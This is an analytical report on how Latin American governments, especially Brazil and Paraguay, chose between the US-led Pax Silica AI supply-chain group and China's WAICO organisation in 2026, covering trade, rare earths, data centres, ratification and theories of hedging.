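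Amorim also distinguished between multipolarity, in which several powers share influence, and multilateralism, in which countries act through common institutions. He said both were needed, because the world could split into spheres of influence without multilateralism, and major powers could use international organisations to serve their own agendas without multipolarity. The second warning could apply to WAICO, since China proposed and hosts it, though Amorim was not reported to have mentioned the organisation.

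Henning Speck, chief of staff at Germany's foreign ministry, voiced a similar worry at the conference, describing a world hardening into "two techno-spheres". He said sovereignty meant controlling one's own infrastructure, services and data, but that countries needed partners to do so. Larissa Wachholz of CEBRI, the Brazilian think tank that helped organise the event, said Brazil applied the same investment rules regardless of where the capital came from. She added that Americans and Europeans worried about Chinese money in Brazil were welcome to invest too.

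### Was Brazil invited to join Pax Silica?

No American invitation to Brazil to join Pax Silica has come to light, nor has a Brazilian refusal. The headline of Correio do Brasil's *Brasil rejeita ‘Pax Silica’, e integra governança global de IA* (2026) says that Brazil rejected the group. But the article's introduction closely matches a passage in León's *Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (2026) that compares the two initiatives without mentioning an offer or a refusal. The headline writer probably treated signing with China as a rejection of the American group, though a country can sign both texts, as Kazakhstan has.

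In August, Matthew Lowe, the economic counsellor at the US embassy, complained that Brazil had ignored Trump's proposals on critical minerals, according to *EUA dizem que Brasil ignorou propostas sobre minerais críticos* (de Paula, 2026). This is the closest thing on record to a Brazilian answer to Pax Silica, but it is only the American account and concerns only minerals.

Brazil's membership of BRICS would not have ruled out an invitation to Pax Silica, because India and the United Arab Emirates belong to both groups. Brazil's disagreement with the United States over digital sovereignty is a bigger difficulty. Jacob Helberg, the US official who designed Pax Silica, attacked the idea of digital sovereignty in an article that León quotes. He wrote that the UN was moving towards a world in which every country has its own computers, data and models. He predicted that the result would be "synchronised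 mediocrity", with each country rebuilding last year's technology while American companies invented the future. He thought other countries would gain more by using what those companies have already built.

India, like Brazil, is paying for its own AI models and computing centres, and Washington still admitted it to Pax Silica. Brazil could therefore probably join even with this disagreement if both governments wanted it to, but Lula's government has shown no public interest.

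### Trade, investment and technology

Brazil trades more with China than with the United States, but American companies have a stronger position in computing than Chinese ones. Amounts in reais are converted below at the early August 2026 rate of about 5.09 to the dollar.

| Area | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil's goods exports, 2025 | About $38 billion | About $100 billion |
| Brazil's goods imports, 2025 | About $45 billion | About $71 billion |
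| Investment | Largest stock of foreign direct investment | About $4.2 billion of new investment in 2024 |
| Rare earths | $2.8 billion bid for Brazil's only producing mine | About 91 per cent of world refining |
| Data centres and cloud | Microsoft plans worth 14.7 billion reais ($2.9 billion) and Amazon plans worth 10.1 billion ($2 billion) | TikTok plans worth more than 200 billion reais ($39 billion); Huawei also sells cloud services |
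| AI chips | Nvidia is the leading supplier | Huawei offers an alternative; the governments are discussing semiconductors |
| Recent trade restrictions | Extra tariffs of 40 per cent from August 2025, later reduced | Extra tariff of 55 per cent on beef above a quota, from January 2026 |

China overtook the United States as Brazil's main trading partner in 2009, according to Stuenkel's report for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Multi-Alignment as Strategy*. Brazil now sells about 2.6 times as much to China as to the United States. If it lost a tenth of its sales to China and found no other buyers, its total exports would fall by about 2.9 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent if it lost a tenth of its sales to the United States.

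These totals understate how much the American market matters to Brazilian industry. China mainly buys soya, iron ore and crude oil, whereas the United States also buys aircraft, steel products and machinery. A soya exporter can find another buyer more easily than an aircraft maker can replace American customers with Chinese ones. According to Stuenkel, the security establishment also considers strong ties with Washington indispensable.

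Chinese investors have moved into Brazilian manufacturing and energy. The carmaker BYD took over a former Ford factory in Bahia, and Chinese companies own large parts of the electricity grid. Forum Macao reports that Brazil and China have also intensified talks on cloud computing, semiconductors, digital infrastructure and critical minerals, but it names no contract that followed.

#### Tariffs and the talks with Washington

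In the summer of 2025 Trump added a 40 per cent tariff to the 10 per cent that most Brazilian goods already faced. He exempted hundreds of products, including aircraft and orange juice. His order cited the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president and a Trump ally, and Brazilian court orders against American social media companies. He could not make his usual complaint about a trade deficit, because the United States sells more to Brazil than it buys.

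The tariffs hurt particular exporters more than the economy as a whole. Sales to the United States fell by about 7 per cent in 2025, but Brazil's total exports reached a record, helped by higher sales to China. In November 2025 Trump removed the extra tariff from beef, coffee and some other foods, which were becoming expensive for American shoppers.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorise tariffs. Brazil still faced the threat of tariffs, because in July 2025 Washington had opened a separate investigation of Brazilian trade practices under a law that does allow them. The investigation covered subjects such as digital trade, electronic payments and ethanol.

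The Star reported that in later talks, in May 2026, Lula told Trump that Brazil's rare earth deposits were open to any investors, including American and Chinese ones, who would refine the material in Brazil. If Lowe was right that Brazil ignored the American proposals, the reason may be that the two governments wanted different things. Lula offered American companies equal access, whereas Argentina had promised the United States priority in February.

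Washington has other ways to reach Brazilian minerals. De Paula's article was labelled "focus on private enterprise", and American companies and lenders can deal directly with mine owners. In September, for example, the US Trade and Development Agency had more projects in Brazil than in Argentina.

#### Large reserves of rare earths and little output

Stuenkel writes that Brazil has between 19 and 23 per cent of the world's known rare earth reserves, second only to China. But Brazil has barely begun to mine them. American government geologists estimated its 2024 output at about 20 tonnes, out of 390,000 tonnes worldwide.

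That estimate covers the first year of commercial production at Serra Verde, a mine in the state of Goiás, so output should rise. Planned output in the mine's first phase is about 5,000 tonnes a year, which would give Brazil about 1.3 per cent of world output at 2024 levels, still far below its share of reserves. However, the deposit is rich in the heavier rare earths that magnets need to work at high temperatures, and few mines outside Asia produce these.

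American and Chinese interests also meet most directly at the Serra Verde mine. The mine has sold its early output to China because few companies elsewhere can separate the metals. A US company has bid $2.8 billion for the mine, and by June opponents had challenged the deal in Brazil's Supreme Court, according to The Star. An American owner could redirect the output to other countries, but only once refineries there were ready to process it.

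Lula's government wants some of the refining done in Brazil, and in June it was promoting a critical minerals bill with $5 billion in tax credits. His condition that investors refine locally applies to all, but Chinese companies may find it harder to meet. China has banned exports of rare earth separation technology since late 2023, so a Chinese refinery in Brazil could need Beijing's permission. American companies face no such ban, but they have much less refining experience. The policy therefore fits Washington's wish to reduce dependence on China better than the dispute over the American proposals suggests.

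#### Data centres, cloud services and 5G

TikTok's planned data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará is much larger than the Microsoft and Amazon plans. The company announced it in December 2025, and most of the money is still to be spent. American export rules restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate, and these rules apply to TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance. The largest Chinese technology project in Brazil may therefore depend partly on what the American government allows.

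For now, replacing American cloud companies would be expensive. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, told León that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects at his university, he would have to spend 5 million on cloud storage from a company such as Amazon or Huawei. He would prefer to spend that money on Brazilian infrastructure and expertise, but the infrastructure does not yet exist on the scale he needs.

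In an earlier dispute over Chinese technology, Brazil let Huawei help build its 5G infrastructure despite pressure from Washington, but created a separate, secure network for government use, Stuenkel writes. This kept Chinese equipment available to commercial operators and addressed some of the security concerns. The approach would be harder to repeat for AI, because a data centre's chips, software and cloud services usually have to work together. Stuenkel also expects balancing between the two powers to become more difficult as the American and Chinese technology spheres move apart.

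### Brazil's AI plan and bill

Brazil published its national AI plan in July 2024, two years before it signed the WAICO agreement. The plan provides for about 23 billion reais (4.5 billion dollars) of spending by 2028. About 13.8 billion reais is meant for innovation in companies and 5.8 billion for infrastructure and AI development. The rest covers public services, training and regulation. Brazil also aims to own one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers.

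The sum is large for Brazilian science but small for the AI industry. The data centre that OpenAI has proposed in Argentina would cost more than five times as much as Brazil's plan. Brazil therefore has little hope of matching the leading companies and has more to gain from adapting others' models.

WAICO could be useful here because its founding declaration supports open-source AI, which anybody can study, modify and run on their own servers. A hospital could use such a model without sending patient records abroad, and the supplier could not suddenly cut off access. Ettore Arpini, who founded Plures, an organisation that helps to train AI professionals, told León that a decision in Washington could freeze an economy that relied on an American model. The US order in June to suspend foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models made that danger more plausible.

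Brazil can already download Chinese models without WAICO, but it lacks the computing power to run and adapt them. Silveira warned that without its own infrastructure, Brazil could not even absorb the knowledge that China shares. He and Arpini also saw a commercial motive for Beijing, since countries that adopt Chinese models may buy Chinese infrastructure to run them.

Brazil also wants to regulate AI more strictly than Washington would like. The Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still considering it at the start of 2026. The Senate's version would

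- ban some uses of AI that it considers too dangerous;
- impose extra duties on high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job;
- require developers to pay for copyrighted works used in training;
- allow fines of up to 50 million reais, or 2 per cent of a company's Brazilian turnover, for each violation.

Dweck defended regulation again in November 2026, saying technology should support people and be "totally subordinate to human decisions" (Rodrigues, 2026, *Dweck defende regulação tecnológica e papel indutor do Estado*). Such views are hard to reconcile with the US-sponsored AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over strict regulation. But they would not necessarily keep Brazil out of Pax Silica, because the European Union joined even though it has a strict AI law.

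Regulation has already caused trouble with Washington. In July, Opera Mundi, the news site that published Farinelli's article, reported that Republicans were urging Trump to respond to a Brazilian bill on large technology companies. Joining WAICO does little to settle this dispute, because the organization's known functions do not include regulating American platforms or protecting members from tariffs.

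### AI in BRICS and the United Nations

Brazil was working on international AI rules before China proposed WAICO. It promoted ethical standards for AI through the G20, the group of major economies, which it chaired in 2024. The next year it chaired BRICS and made AI governance one of its six priorities, alongside others such as health, trade and climate change. Ambassador Maurício Lyrio, Brazil's chief BRICS negotiator, said the group wanted to strengthen existing global institutions, not weaken them, according to Brasil de Fato.

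In July 2025, BRICS leaders adopted a statement in Rio de Janeiro that gave the United Nations the central role in governing AI. China proposed WAICO later that month. The proposal is compatible with the statement in principle, because WAICO is supposed to work with UN bodies. But governments have limited staff and money for AI diplomacy, and a busy organisation in Shanghai could draw some of those resources away from the UN.

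Lula has argued in international forums that AI must not become a privilege of a few countries or a tool for billionaires to manipulate people. León reports that Lula wants governments to oversee AI through a system in which every state has a seat. WAICO only partly meets this standard. Any country may apply to join, but fewer than 40 had signed by November, and the United States was not among them. The UN is still the only body that includes nearly every state.

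BRICS has also brought Brazilian researchers into contact with Chinese institutions. The programme of a BRICS forum on AI included the announcement of a partnership between the University of São Paulo and the China-BRICS AI centre. The university could use that partnership for training or joint research before WAICO starts work.

Stuenkel sees limits to what Brazil can achieve through such groups. Brazil has influence over rules, partly because its data protection law, modelled on the EU's, made it a reference for other developing countries. But it lacks the investment and capacity for innovation to turn that influence into technological power. In BRICS it also faces China's growing dominance, and it opposed the expansion that began in 2023. Brazil could face the same problem in WAICO, without India, which can help balance China in BRICS.

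### Approval by Congress and the October election

The agreement does not bind Brazil yet. The government said after the signing that membership would follow the country's internal procedures, including possible ratification, TeleSíntese reported. Under the constitution, the president negotiates treaties and Congress must approve those that create significant commitments. The process normally has five steps:

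1. The president sends the text to Congress with an explanation from the ministers concerned.
2. Committees in the Chamber of Deputies examine it, and the full chamber votes.
3. The Senate does the same.
4. If both chambers approve the text, Congress issues a legislative decree.
5. The president can then ratify the treaty and publish it as part of Brazilian law.

Each chamber of Congress can approve the WAICO agreement by a simple majority if a quorum is present. There is no deadline for the president to submit the text or for Congress to vote. Lula is not known to have submitted the agreement by early December 2026, and neither chamber is known to have voted on it by then.

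Brazil has taken very different amounts of time to follow through after signing agreements to join other international bodies in China. It signed the agreement for the BRICS development bank, based in Shanghai, in July 2014, and Congress approved it within a year. It signed the founding articles of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, based in Beijing, in June 2015 but became a member only in November 2020. Both banks offered loans, which gave Brazil a clearer financial reason to join than WAICO does.

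Lula's re-election made ratification more likely. He won the runoff on 25 October with 51.79 per cent of valid votes, to 48.21 per cent for Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, the former president's son, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Bolsonaro had led the first round by about two points. He rejected the result and asked for its annulment after a late decision to extend voting by two hours led to chaos at some polling places, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). Lula's new term is due to start on 5 January 2027.

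The president whose government signed the agreement can therefore take it to Congress himself. A Bolsonaro government could have stopped the process by never submitting the text, though it might not have done so. Stuenkel notes that Flávio's father was openly pro-Trump as president but preserved Brazil's ties with China. Brazil's 5G auction, held during his term, left Huawei free to supply the operators.

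Lula's difficulty will be the new conservative Congress, which he promised after the election to work with. Some members may oppose an organisation led by China, or use the vote to extract concessions on other matters. But the farm lobby is one of the strongest groups in Congress, and China buys most of Brazil's exported soya. Many conservatives therefore have constituents who would not welcome a quarrel with Beijing.

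Domestic AI policy may also draw Lula's attention away from WAICO. In his victory speech he called for stronger digital regulation, said Brazil had defeated foreign interference through digital platforms, and declared that the country was "no one's backyard". New rules for those platforms would probably require far more of his political capital than the WAICO agreement, and would be more likely to provoke Washington.

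## Paraguay's later signature and the countries in neither group

Paraguay signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 23 October 2026, becoming its 26th signatory. Foreign Minister Rubén Ramírez Lezcano signed at the State Department in Washington, alongside Jacob Helberg, according to La Nación's *Paraguay busca ganar protagonismo tecnológico tras su ingreso a Pax Silica* (2026). President Santiago Peña presented the accession as a result of his recent state visit to the United States.

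Paraguay had already moved closer to Washington in other fields that year. Wright-Lee writes that it was one of five Latin American countries to reach minerals agreements with the United States around the February meeting in Washington. On 10 March its Chamber of Deputies approved a defence agreement on the temporary presence of American military personnel, according to IntelliNews' *Paraguay seals defence pact with US amid Washington’s Latin America push* (2026). LatinNews' *PARAGUAY* (2026) reported that the two governments signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement on 4 August.

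### Hydropower and minerals

The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026) describes the signature as a pledge of hydropower and critical minerals to the American AI supply chain. The published wording is looser. According to La Nación's *Peña consolida alianza estratégica en tecnología e IA con los EE. UU* (2026), the two governments reaffirmed a commitment to use both resources to develop infrastructure in the Americas for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. They announced no amount of electricity, price or date.

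Electricity is the more valuable part of Paraguay's offer, because the country has no large mine for critical minerals. Paraguay and Brazil each own half of the Itaipú dam, which can generate 14,000 megawatts. A 500-megawatt data centre, the size OpenAI has proposed in Argentina, would use about 7 per cent of Paraguay's half of that capacity when running at full power.

Paraguay has long used only part of its share of Itaipú's electricity. It sells the rest to Brazil, the only buyer allowed under the 1973 treaty that created the dam. A data centre in Paraguay would use that power domestically, where it could support more jobs and investment than it does as an export. Brazil would then have less Paraguayan electricity to buy.

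The newspaper ABC Color was more critical of the deal, reporting in its headline on the day of the signature that the government had agreed to "cede" energy and rare earths for AI centres (Riveros (2026), in *Gobierno firma con EE.UU. ceder energía y tierras raras para centros IA*). Paraguayans use the same verb for the power that goes to Brazil, often at prices they consider unfair. But no known term of the Declaration transfers energy or minerals, and Paraguay would still have to negotiate a contract with each company that wanted them. Whether it gets a fair price will depend on those contracts.

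Peña expects more investment and jobs. He also said that Paraguayans had "stopped being consumers of technology to become producers", which was premature. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre supplies land and electricity, while the company usually keeps the chips, the models and most of the skilled work. Paraguay could gain more by reserving some of the computing power for its own universities and firms, but there are no reports that the government has asked for this.

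During his visit Peña also met Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business. They discussed using AI in farming, medicine, transport, security, education and government services, and Peña promoted Paraguay's power as clean and available around the clock. The supply is not always reliable, however, because droughts on the Paraná river reduce Itaipú's output and weak transmission lines cause power cuts in hot weather. Paraguay's own demand is also growing, so it cannot count on having the same surplus in ten years. The nuclear agreement would be more useful if data centres and other new users used up that surplus.

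No company is known to have announced a project in Paraguay by early December as a result of the accession. Three days after the signature, Helberg was still speaking in general terms about the country's minerals and hydropower (Riveros, 2026, *EE.UU., destaca energía y minerales críticos de Paraguay para “superinteligencia”*).

Paraguay did not join every part of Pax Silica's work either. In November ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology, but none of Pax Silica's Latin American members did. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The Latin American members have little advanced AI technology to protect, but they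 may later want to import it, and the ten signatories could by then have settled how it should be guarded.

### Paraguay's recognition of Taiwan

Paraguay has recognised Taiwan since 1957 and is the only South American country that still does. China has no diplomatic relations with governments that recognise Taiwan, so Paraguay has no embassy in Beijing. Última Hora's *Paraguay se une a Pax Silica, la alianza de EEUU* (2026) described Pax Silica as a coalition meant to counter China. That aim would worry most governments in the region more than it worries Paraguay's.

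Paraguay is unlikely to be able to join WAICO because it recognises Taiwan. China founded and hosts WAICO, and would have an obvious reason to demand that Paraguay end that recognition first, though it has not publicly set this condition for membership. The known terms of the WAICO agreement do not exclude countries that recognise Taiwan, and Paraguay takes part in some regional diplomacy with China through the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), which holds regular talks with Beijing.

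Paraguay could in theory change sides. Its farmers would like better access to the Chinese market, and in 2023 the main opposition candidate for president, Efraín Alegre, proposed reviewing relations with Taiwan but lost to Peña. Honduras switched from Taiwan to Beijing in 2023, but in February 2026 it was considering switching back, according to Wright-Lee.

For now, Taiwan is part of Paraguay's AI plans. At his meeting with Carlson, Peña presented Yguazú Digital, a project his government is developing with Taiwan. According to Observatorio Asia Pacífico, he had also led a mission to Taiwan and the Philippines that produced agreements on cybersecurity and data infrastructure, and improved Paraguayan meat's access to Asian markets. Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica meetings, so Paraguay's ties to Taiwan fit well with its ties to Pax Silica.

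Paraguay therefore took less risk than Chile, whose largest customer is China. Paraguay's 2026 agreements with Washington cover minerals, defence, nuclear energy and AI, as one would expect from an aligned country. The usual downside of alignment is harder to find, since Paraguay had no official relationship with Beijing to damage.

### Mexico, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay

Mexico, Colombia, Peru and Uruguay had joined neither group by early December 2026, as far as the published lists show. Only Paraguay is known to have joined Pax Silica since Kertai's count in August, and none of the four is on SESEC's list of WAICO signatories. One later signatory remains unidentified, but it is unlikely to be any of them, because a signature by Mexico or Colombia would have attracted wide coverage and there is no report of one by Peru or Uruguay.

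It is unconfirmed whether any of the four signed the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex reported that the State Department published the signatories' names in June, but none of the four governments is known to have announced signing it. Their absence from Pax Silica does not rule it out, because at least ten of the Statement's signatories were outside the group.

None of the four governments has publicly refused to join either group, and none is known to have said that it is considering membership. They may be outside Pax Silica simply because they were not invited. Washington invited Argentina and Panama to the June summit, but no invitation to any of the four is on record. A lack of invitation is a poor explanation for their absence from the Chinese-led WAICO, because Beijing said in November that it would welcome more members.

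#### Mexico

Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, the USMCA, is the best-documented influence on its position. The agreement set a joint review for 1 July 2026, six days after the Pax Silica summit and about two weeks before the WAICO ceremony. If all three governments agree to extend the USMCA, it will run until 2042. Otherwise they must review it every year, and it will expire in 2036. Mexico sends more than four fifths of its exports to the United States, so it had a strong reason not to provoke Washington by joining a Chinese-led organisation that summer.

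Mexico had been getting tougher on trade with China. In January 2026 it raised tariffs on many goods from China and other countries with which it has no trade agreement, in some cases to 50 per cent. Its deputy economy minister, Vidal Llerenas, then went to Beijing to ask for more balanced trade. Chinese companies were still interested in Mexico, and BYD and Geely were finalists to buy a car factory there.

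The trade review explains Mexico's absence from Pax Silica less well, because joining would presumably have pleased Washington. Mexico and the United States may have preferred to handle supply chains through the USMCA and their February minerals agreement. Canada, the third USMCA country, is also outside Pax Silica, which fits that explanation, but neither government has confirmed it.

Mexico wants to multiply its semiconductor output and expects a chip plant to open in Querétaro, according to Ruiz (2026) in *Mexico Aims to Build Its Own Chips as Asia Reliance Fades*. This chip production, together with its assembly of AI servers, would make Mexico a more useful member of a supply-chain group than several countries that have joined.

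#### Colombia

The June summit and the July ceremony both fell in the last weeks of Colombian President Gustavo Petro's term, which was due to end on 7 August 2026. Petro could still sign an agreement, but his successor would have to carry it out and, for WAICO, would probably have to take it to Congress.

Petro was also unlikely to join Pax Silica, since the US Treasury had sanctioned him in October 2025. He had brought Colombia into China's Belt and Road Initiative earlier that year, and in February 2026 Colombia chaired a meeting between CELAC and China on their joint plan for 2025 to 2027. His absence from the WAICO ceremony is therefore more surprising than his absence from the June summit, and he does not seem to have explained why he missed the ceremony.

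Political ties with Beijing did not guarantee Chinese investment. In February the Chinese mining equipment company Jiangxi Naipu said it would cancel a planned investment of nearly $150 million in a Colombian gold mine, citing geopolitical risks and volatile prices.

#### Peru

Peru was also about to change governments. Congress had removed President José Jerí in February over undisclosed meetings with a Chinese businessman, and an elected president was due to take office on 28 July, twelve days after the WAICO ceremony. The interim government had little time to take on new commitments, and any dealings with China were politically sensitive.

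Peru has strong reasons to stay on good terms with both powers. China is its largest trading partner and the main buyer of its copper, and the Chinese shipping company COSCO controls the new $1.3 billion port at Chancay. In February a Peruvian court limited the local regulator's oversight of the port, and the Trump administration said China was eroding Peru's sovereignty. Peru still reached a minerals agreement with Washington that month and later joined Chile, Argentina and Bolivia in their minerals declaration.

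None of this would prevent Peru from joining Pax Silica, since Chile joined with similar exports and a similar dependence on China. The change of government better explains why Peru did not sign in June, but this explanation becomes less convincing with each month that the new government goes without deciding.

#### Uruguay

Uruguay's strongest recent commitments are to China. President Yamandú Orsi made a state visit to Beijing in February 2026, the first by a South American leader since the American attack on Venezuela. His delegation, which included business representatives and labour leaders, signed more than twelve agreements covering science and technology, the environment, intellectual property and the meat trade.

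These agreements give Uruguay a reason to be careful about an American initiative aimed at reducing dependence on China, but they do not explain why it stayed out of WAICO. Uruguay may already get what it wants from Beijing directly and have little to gain from an organisation that is still being set up. Joining might also have complicated its relations with American technology companies, including Google, which has been building an $850 million data centre near Montevideo. Orsi's government is not known to have given either reason.

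### Shares of population and output

The countries in neither group have more people and a larger combined economy than the members of either group. The table covers the 20 countries usually counted as Latin America, including Haiti, and leaves out small Caribbean states such as Dominica. The population figures are for 2024 and come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*. Output is 2024 GDP at market exchange rates, from the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2025. The IMF publishes no figure for Cuba, so the output columns omit it.

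| Position in December 2026 | Population | Share of population | Output | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | 88 million | 14% | $1.2 trillion | 18% |
| WAICO signatories: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | 258 million | 40% | $2.3 trillion | 35% |
| Neither: Mexico, Colombia, Peru, Uruguay | 221 million | 34% | $2.6 trillion | 40% |
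| Neither: Bolivia, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras | 83 million | 13% | $0.5 trillion | 7% |

The population shares add up to 101 because of rounding. Countries that signed neither text have about 47 per cent of both the region's population and its output. Leaving out El Salvador, whose membership is unconfirmed, would lower Pax Silica's share of population by about one percentage point and its share of output by about half a point. Including Cuba, at the World Bank's 2020 output figure of about $107 billion, would raise WAICO's share of output by about one point. The World Bank figure uses an official exchange rate that greatly overstates the size of Cuba's economy.

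The relative size of the two groups depends mostly on Brazil and Mexico. Without Brazil, the other three WAICO signatories have 7 per cent of the region's population and, excluding Cuba, about 2 per cent of its output. If Mexico joined Pax Silica, the American-led group's share of regional output would rise from 18 to 46 per cent.

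## How analysts explain the choices

The Rio Times, an English-language newspaper that covers Latin America for investors, explained the June and July signatures in different ways. On 26 June, Silva called Pax Silica an "AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China". The same day, Vargas (2026) wrote in *The Chip Enclosure* that the chip industry was "being deliberately fragmented", under a headline about Pax Silica walling off China "one quiet signature at a time". On 3 August, Silva described Brazil's WAICO membership as "a hedge in the US-China AI split".

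The image of a wall fits the trade in chips better than the trade in minerals. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China, and could tighten those limits by cooperating more closely. Argentina and Chile have no comparable restrictions on lithium or copper, and China still buys both from Chile. Silva's August phrase combines two claims, that Brazil is hedging and that the AI world is splitting in two, which need to be tested separately.

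### Is Brazil hedging?

Almost every country trades with both the United States and China, so scholars of hedging look for more than that. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, a Malaysian political scientist, treats it as a form of insurance in *Getting Hedging Right* (2021). In Kuik's account, a government that hedges

- avoids taking sides between the competing powers;
- adopts policies that pull in opposite directions, so that one offsets the risks of another;
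- prepares a fallback position in case relations with one power go wrong.

Darren Lim and Zack Cooper define hedging more strictly in *Reassessing Hedging* (2015). They argue that a country hedges when it leaves real doubt about which power it would side with on security. They consider trade with a rival power weak evidence by itself, since close American allies also trade heavily with China.

| Kuik's criterion | Brazil | Argentina | Chile |
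|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids taking sides | Mostly; it seeks capital and technology from both powers | No; its foreign minister spoke of aligning with Washington | Partly; it calls both partners but ranks Washington first on strategy |
| Has policies that offset each other | Yes; Huawei supplies commercial 5G, but the government has a separate network | Few; Chinese lithium investment continues | Some; it joined Pax Silica and kept a Chinese cable under review |
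| Has a fallback | In computing, partly; in trade, hardly | The Chinese currency swap | Little, especially for lithium |

Brazil comes closest to hedging, mainly because of its work with Chinese companies rather than WAICO. In August, Lula announced a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek, a Chinese company known for speech and language software. The companies will help expand Brazil's national supercomputing capacity and develop AI models in Portuguese, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). Brazil's National Education and Research Network will run the project, with equipment in the state of Rio de Janeiro. This would give Brazilian researchers a fallback if Washington restricted American chips or cloud services, which is protection that WAICO does not yet offer.

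The fallback partnership could itself cause a dispute with the United States if the Brazilian project uses Huawei's Ascend AI chips. Washington put both companies on a trade blacklist in 2019, and in May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using those chips could breach American export controls.

Another Chinese tie makes Brazil's position more balanced in cloud computing. American companies dominate that market, so a Chinese supplier reduces Brazil's dependence on one country. But the tie adds to the imbalance in trade, because Brazil already sells far more to China than to the United States. Silva's reading therefore fits Brazil's AI policy better than its foreign policy as a whole.

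A simpler interpretation is that Brazil buys from both powers because both sell useful things. One way to distinguish this from hedging is to check whether the government has spent money to reduce its risk. It did so when it built a separate government network to limit the risk from Huawei equipment. Signing the WAICO agreement cost almost nothing and does not bind Brazil until it ratifies, so the signature alone is weak evidence of hedging.

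The Rio Times had applied similar reasoning earlier, when Argentina and Paraguay joined President Trump's Peace Council, whose UN-recognised mandate concerns Gaza, and Brazil did not. *Brazil Holds Back as Paraguay and Argentina Join Trump's Peace Council* interpreted Brazil's decision as a bet that restraint preserves flexibility. Restraint also fairly describes Brazil's absence from Pax Silica, but Brazil signed the WAICO agreement at the first ceremony. It was therefore cautious about American initiatives but quick to join a Chinese one, which counts against it on Kuik's first criterion.

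Argentina is better described as aligned, even though it has kept Chinese money in its lithium mines and central bank. Japan and Australia also have large commercial ties with China, and few people would call them neutral. Chile is harder to classify. Kast has taken Washington's side on minerals and security, so Chile fails Lim and Cooper's test, but his government has avoided a final decision against the Chinese cable. Chile seems to be hedging on commerce while aligning with Washington on security.

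Some Chinese scholars describe the whole region as pursuing "diversified hedging" in AI through ties with several outside partners. But the region's signatures are fairly balanced, with six countries in one group and four in the other, because governments disagree with one another. Cuba's good relations with Beijing do not protect Argentina, for example, and none of the 20 Latin American countries is known to have joined both groups.

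### Ideology and the Shield of the Americas

The governments' choices closely match their politics. Conservative presidents led all six countries that joined Pax Silica, and the four WAICO signatories had governments that called themselves left-wing. The Rio Times described the alliance between Milei and Kast in April as a counterweight to Lula and South America's clearest right-wing alignment since Mauricio Macri and Sebastián Piñera governed Argentina and Chile.

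Chile is a useful test because its president changed while its mines and its main customer stayed the same. Under Boric, it quarrelled with Washington over the cable. Kast's government signed a minerals statement with the United States a day after taking office and joined Pax Silica three months later. The comparison is imperfect because Pax Silica was only three months old when Boric left, and Chile may not have been invited by then. Argentina made a similar turn in December 2023, when Milei turned down the BRICS membership that his Peronist predecessor had accepted.

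Ideology is a weaker explanation for which countries stayed out. Mexico, Colombia and Uruguay had left-leaning governments in July, and none signed with China. The United States also does not require partners to have conservative governments, since Britain and Australia had Labour governments when they signed at Pax Silica's launch.

The membership of the Shield of the Americas, a US-led security coalition focused mainly on drug cartels, matches the Pax Silica list even more closely. Trump hosted its first summit near Miami on 7 March 2026. Leaders from ten Latin American countries attended, including Kast, then president-elect, as did the leaders of Guyana and Trinidad and Tobago.

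| Position in December 2026 | Attended the March summit | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Paraguay | None |
| WAICO signatories | None | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Neither | Bolivia, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras | Colombia, Guatemala, Haiti, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay |

El Salvador's place in the first row is now more secure, because EFE's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026), a news agency report from the day of the June summit, lists the country among the new members of Pax Silica.

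The overlap is very unlikely to be chance. The probability that six countries drawn at random from the 20 would all be among the ten that attended is about 0.5 per cent (210 ÷ 38,760). But the table does not show that the security coalition led any country to join Pax Silica. Trump had gathered leaders who were already friendly, and friendly leaders were also the most likely to join an American initiative on AI.

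Both groups also place few legal obligations on their members. *Escudo de las Américas* (Tapia, 2026), an opinion piece about the coalition and Chile, describes three pillars and no treaties. A president who wants to show support for Washington can join either group without ratification by the country's own congress. This makes ideology matter more, since a president's own preferences count for most when no other institution has to agree.

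Friendship with Trump was not enough to bring a country into Pax Silica. The leaders of Bolivia, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Honduras went to Florida in March, but none of the four countries had joined by early December. Washington may not have invited them, or may have thought they had less to contribute.

### Trade and minerals

Trade dependence predicts little about which group a country joined. China is the largest trading partner of Brazil, Chile, Peru and Uruguay, but Brazil signed the WAICO agreement, Chile joined Pax Silica, and Peru and Uruguay did neither. Mexico relies on the American market more than almost any other country but is outside Pax Silica, and Nicaragua signed the WAICO agreement even though the United States is its largest export market.

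Trade seems to affect what governments do after signing more than what they sign, probably because neither signature changes anybody's access to a market. It gives Kast a reason to leave the cable undecided and Milei a reason to stay open to Chinese mining companies.

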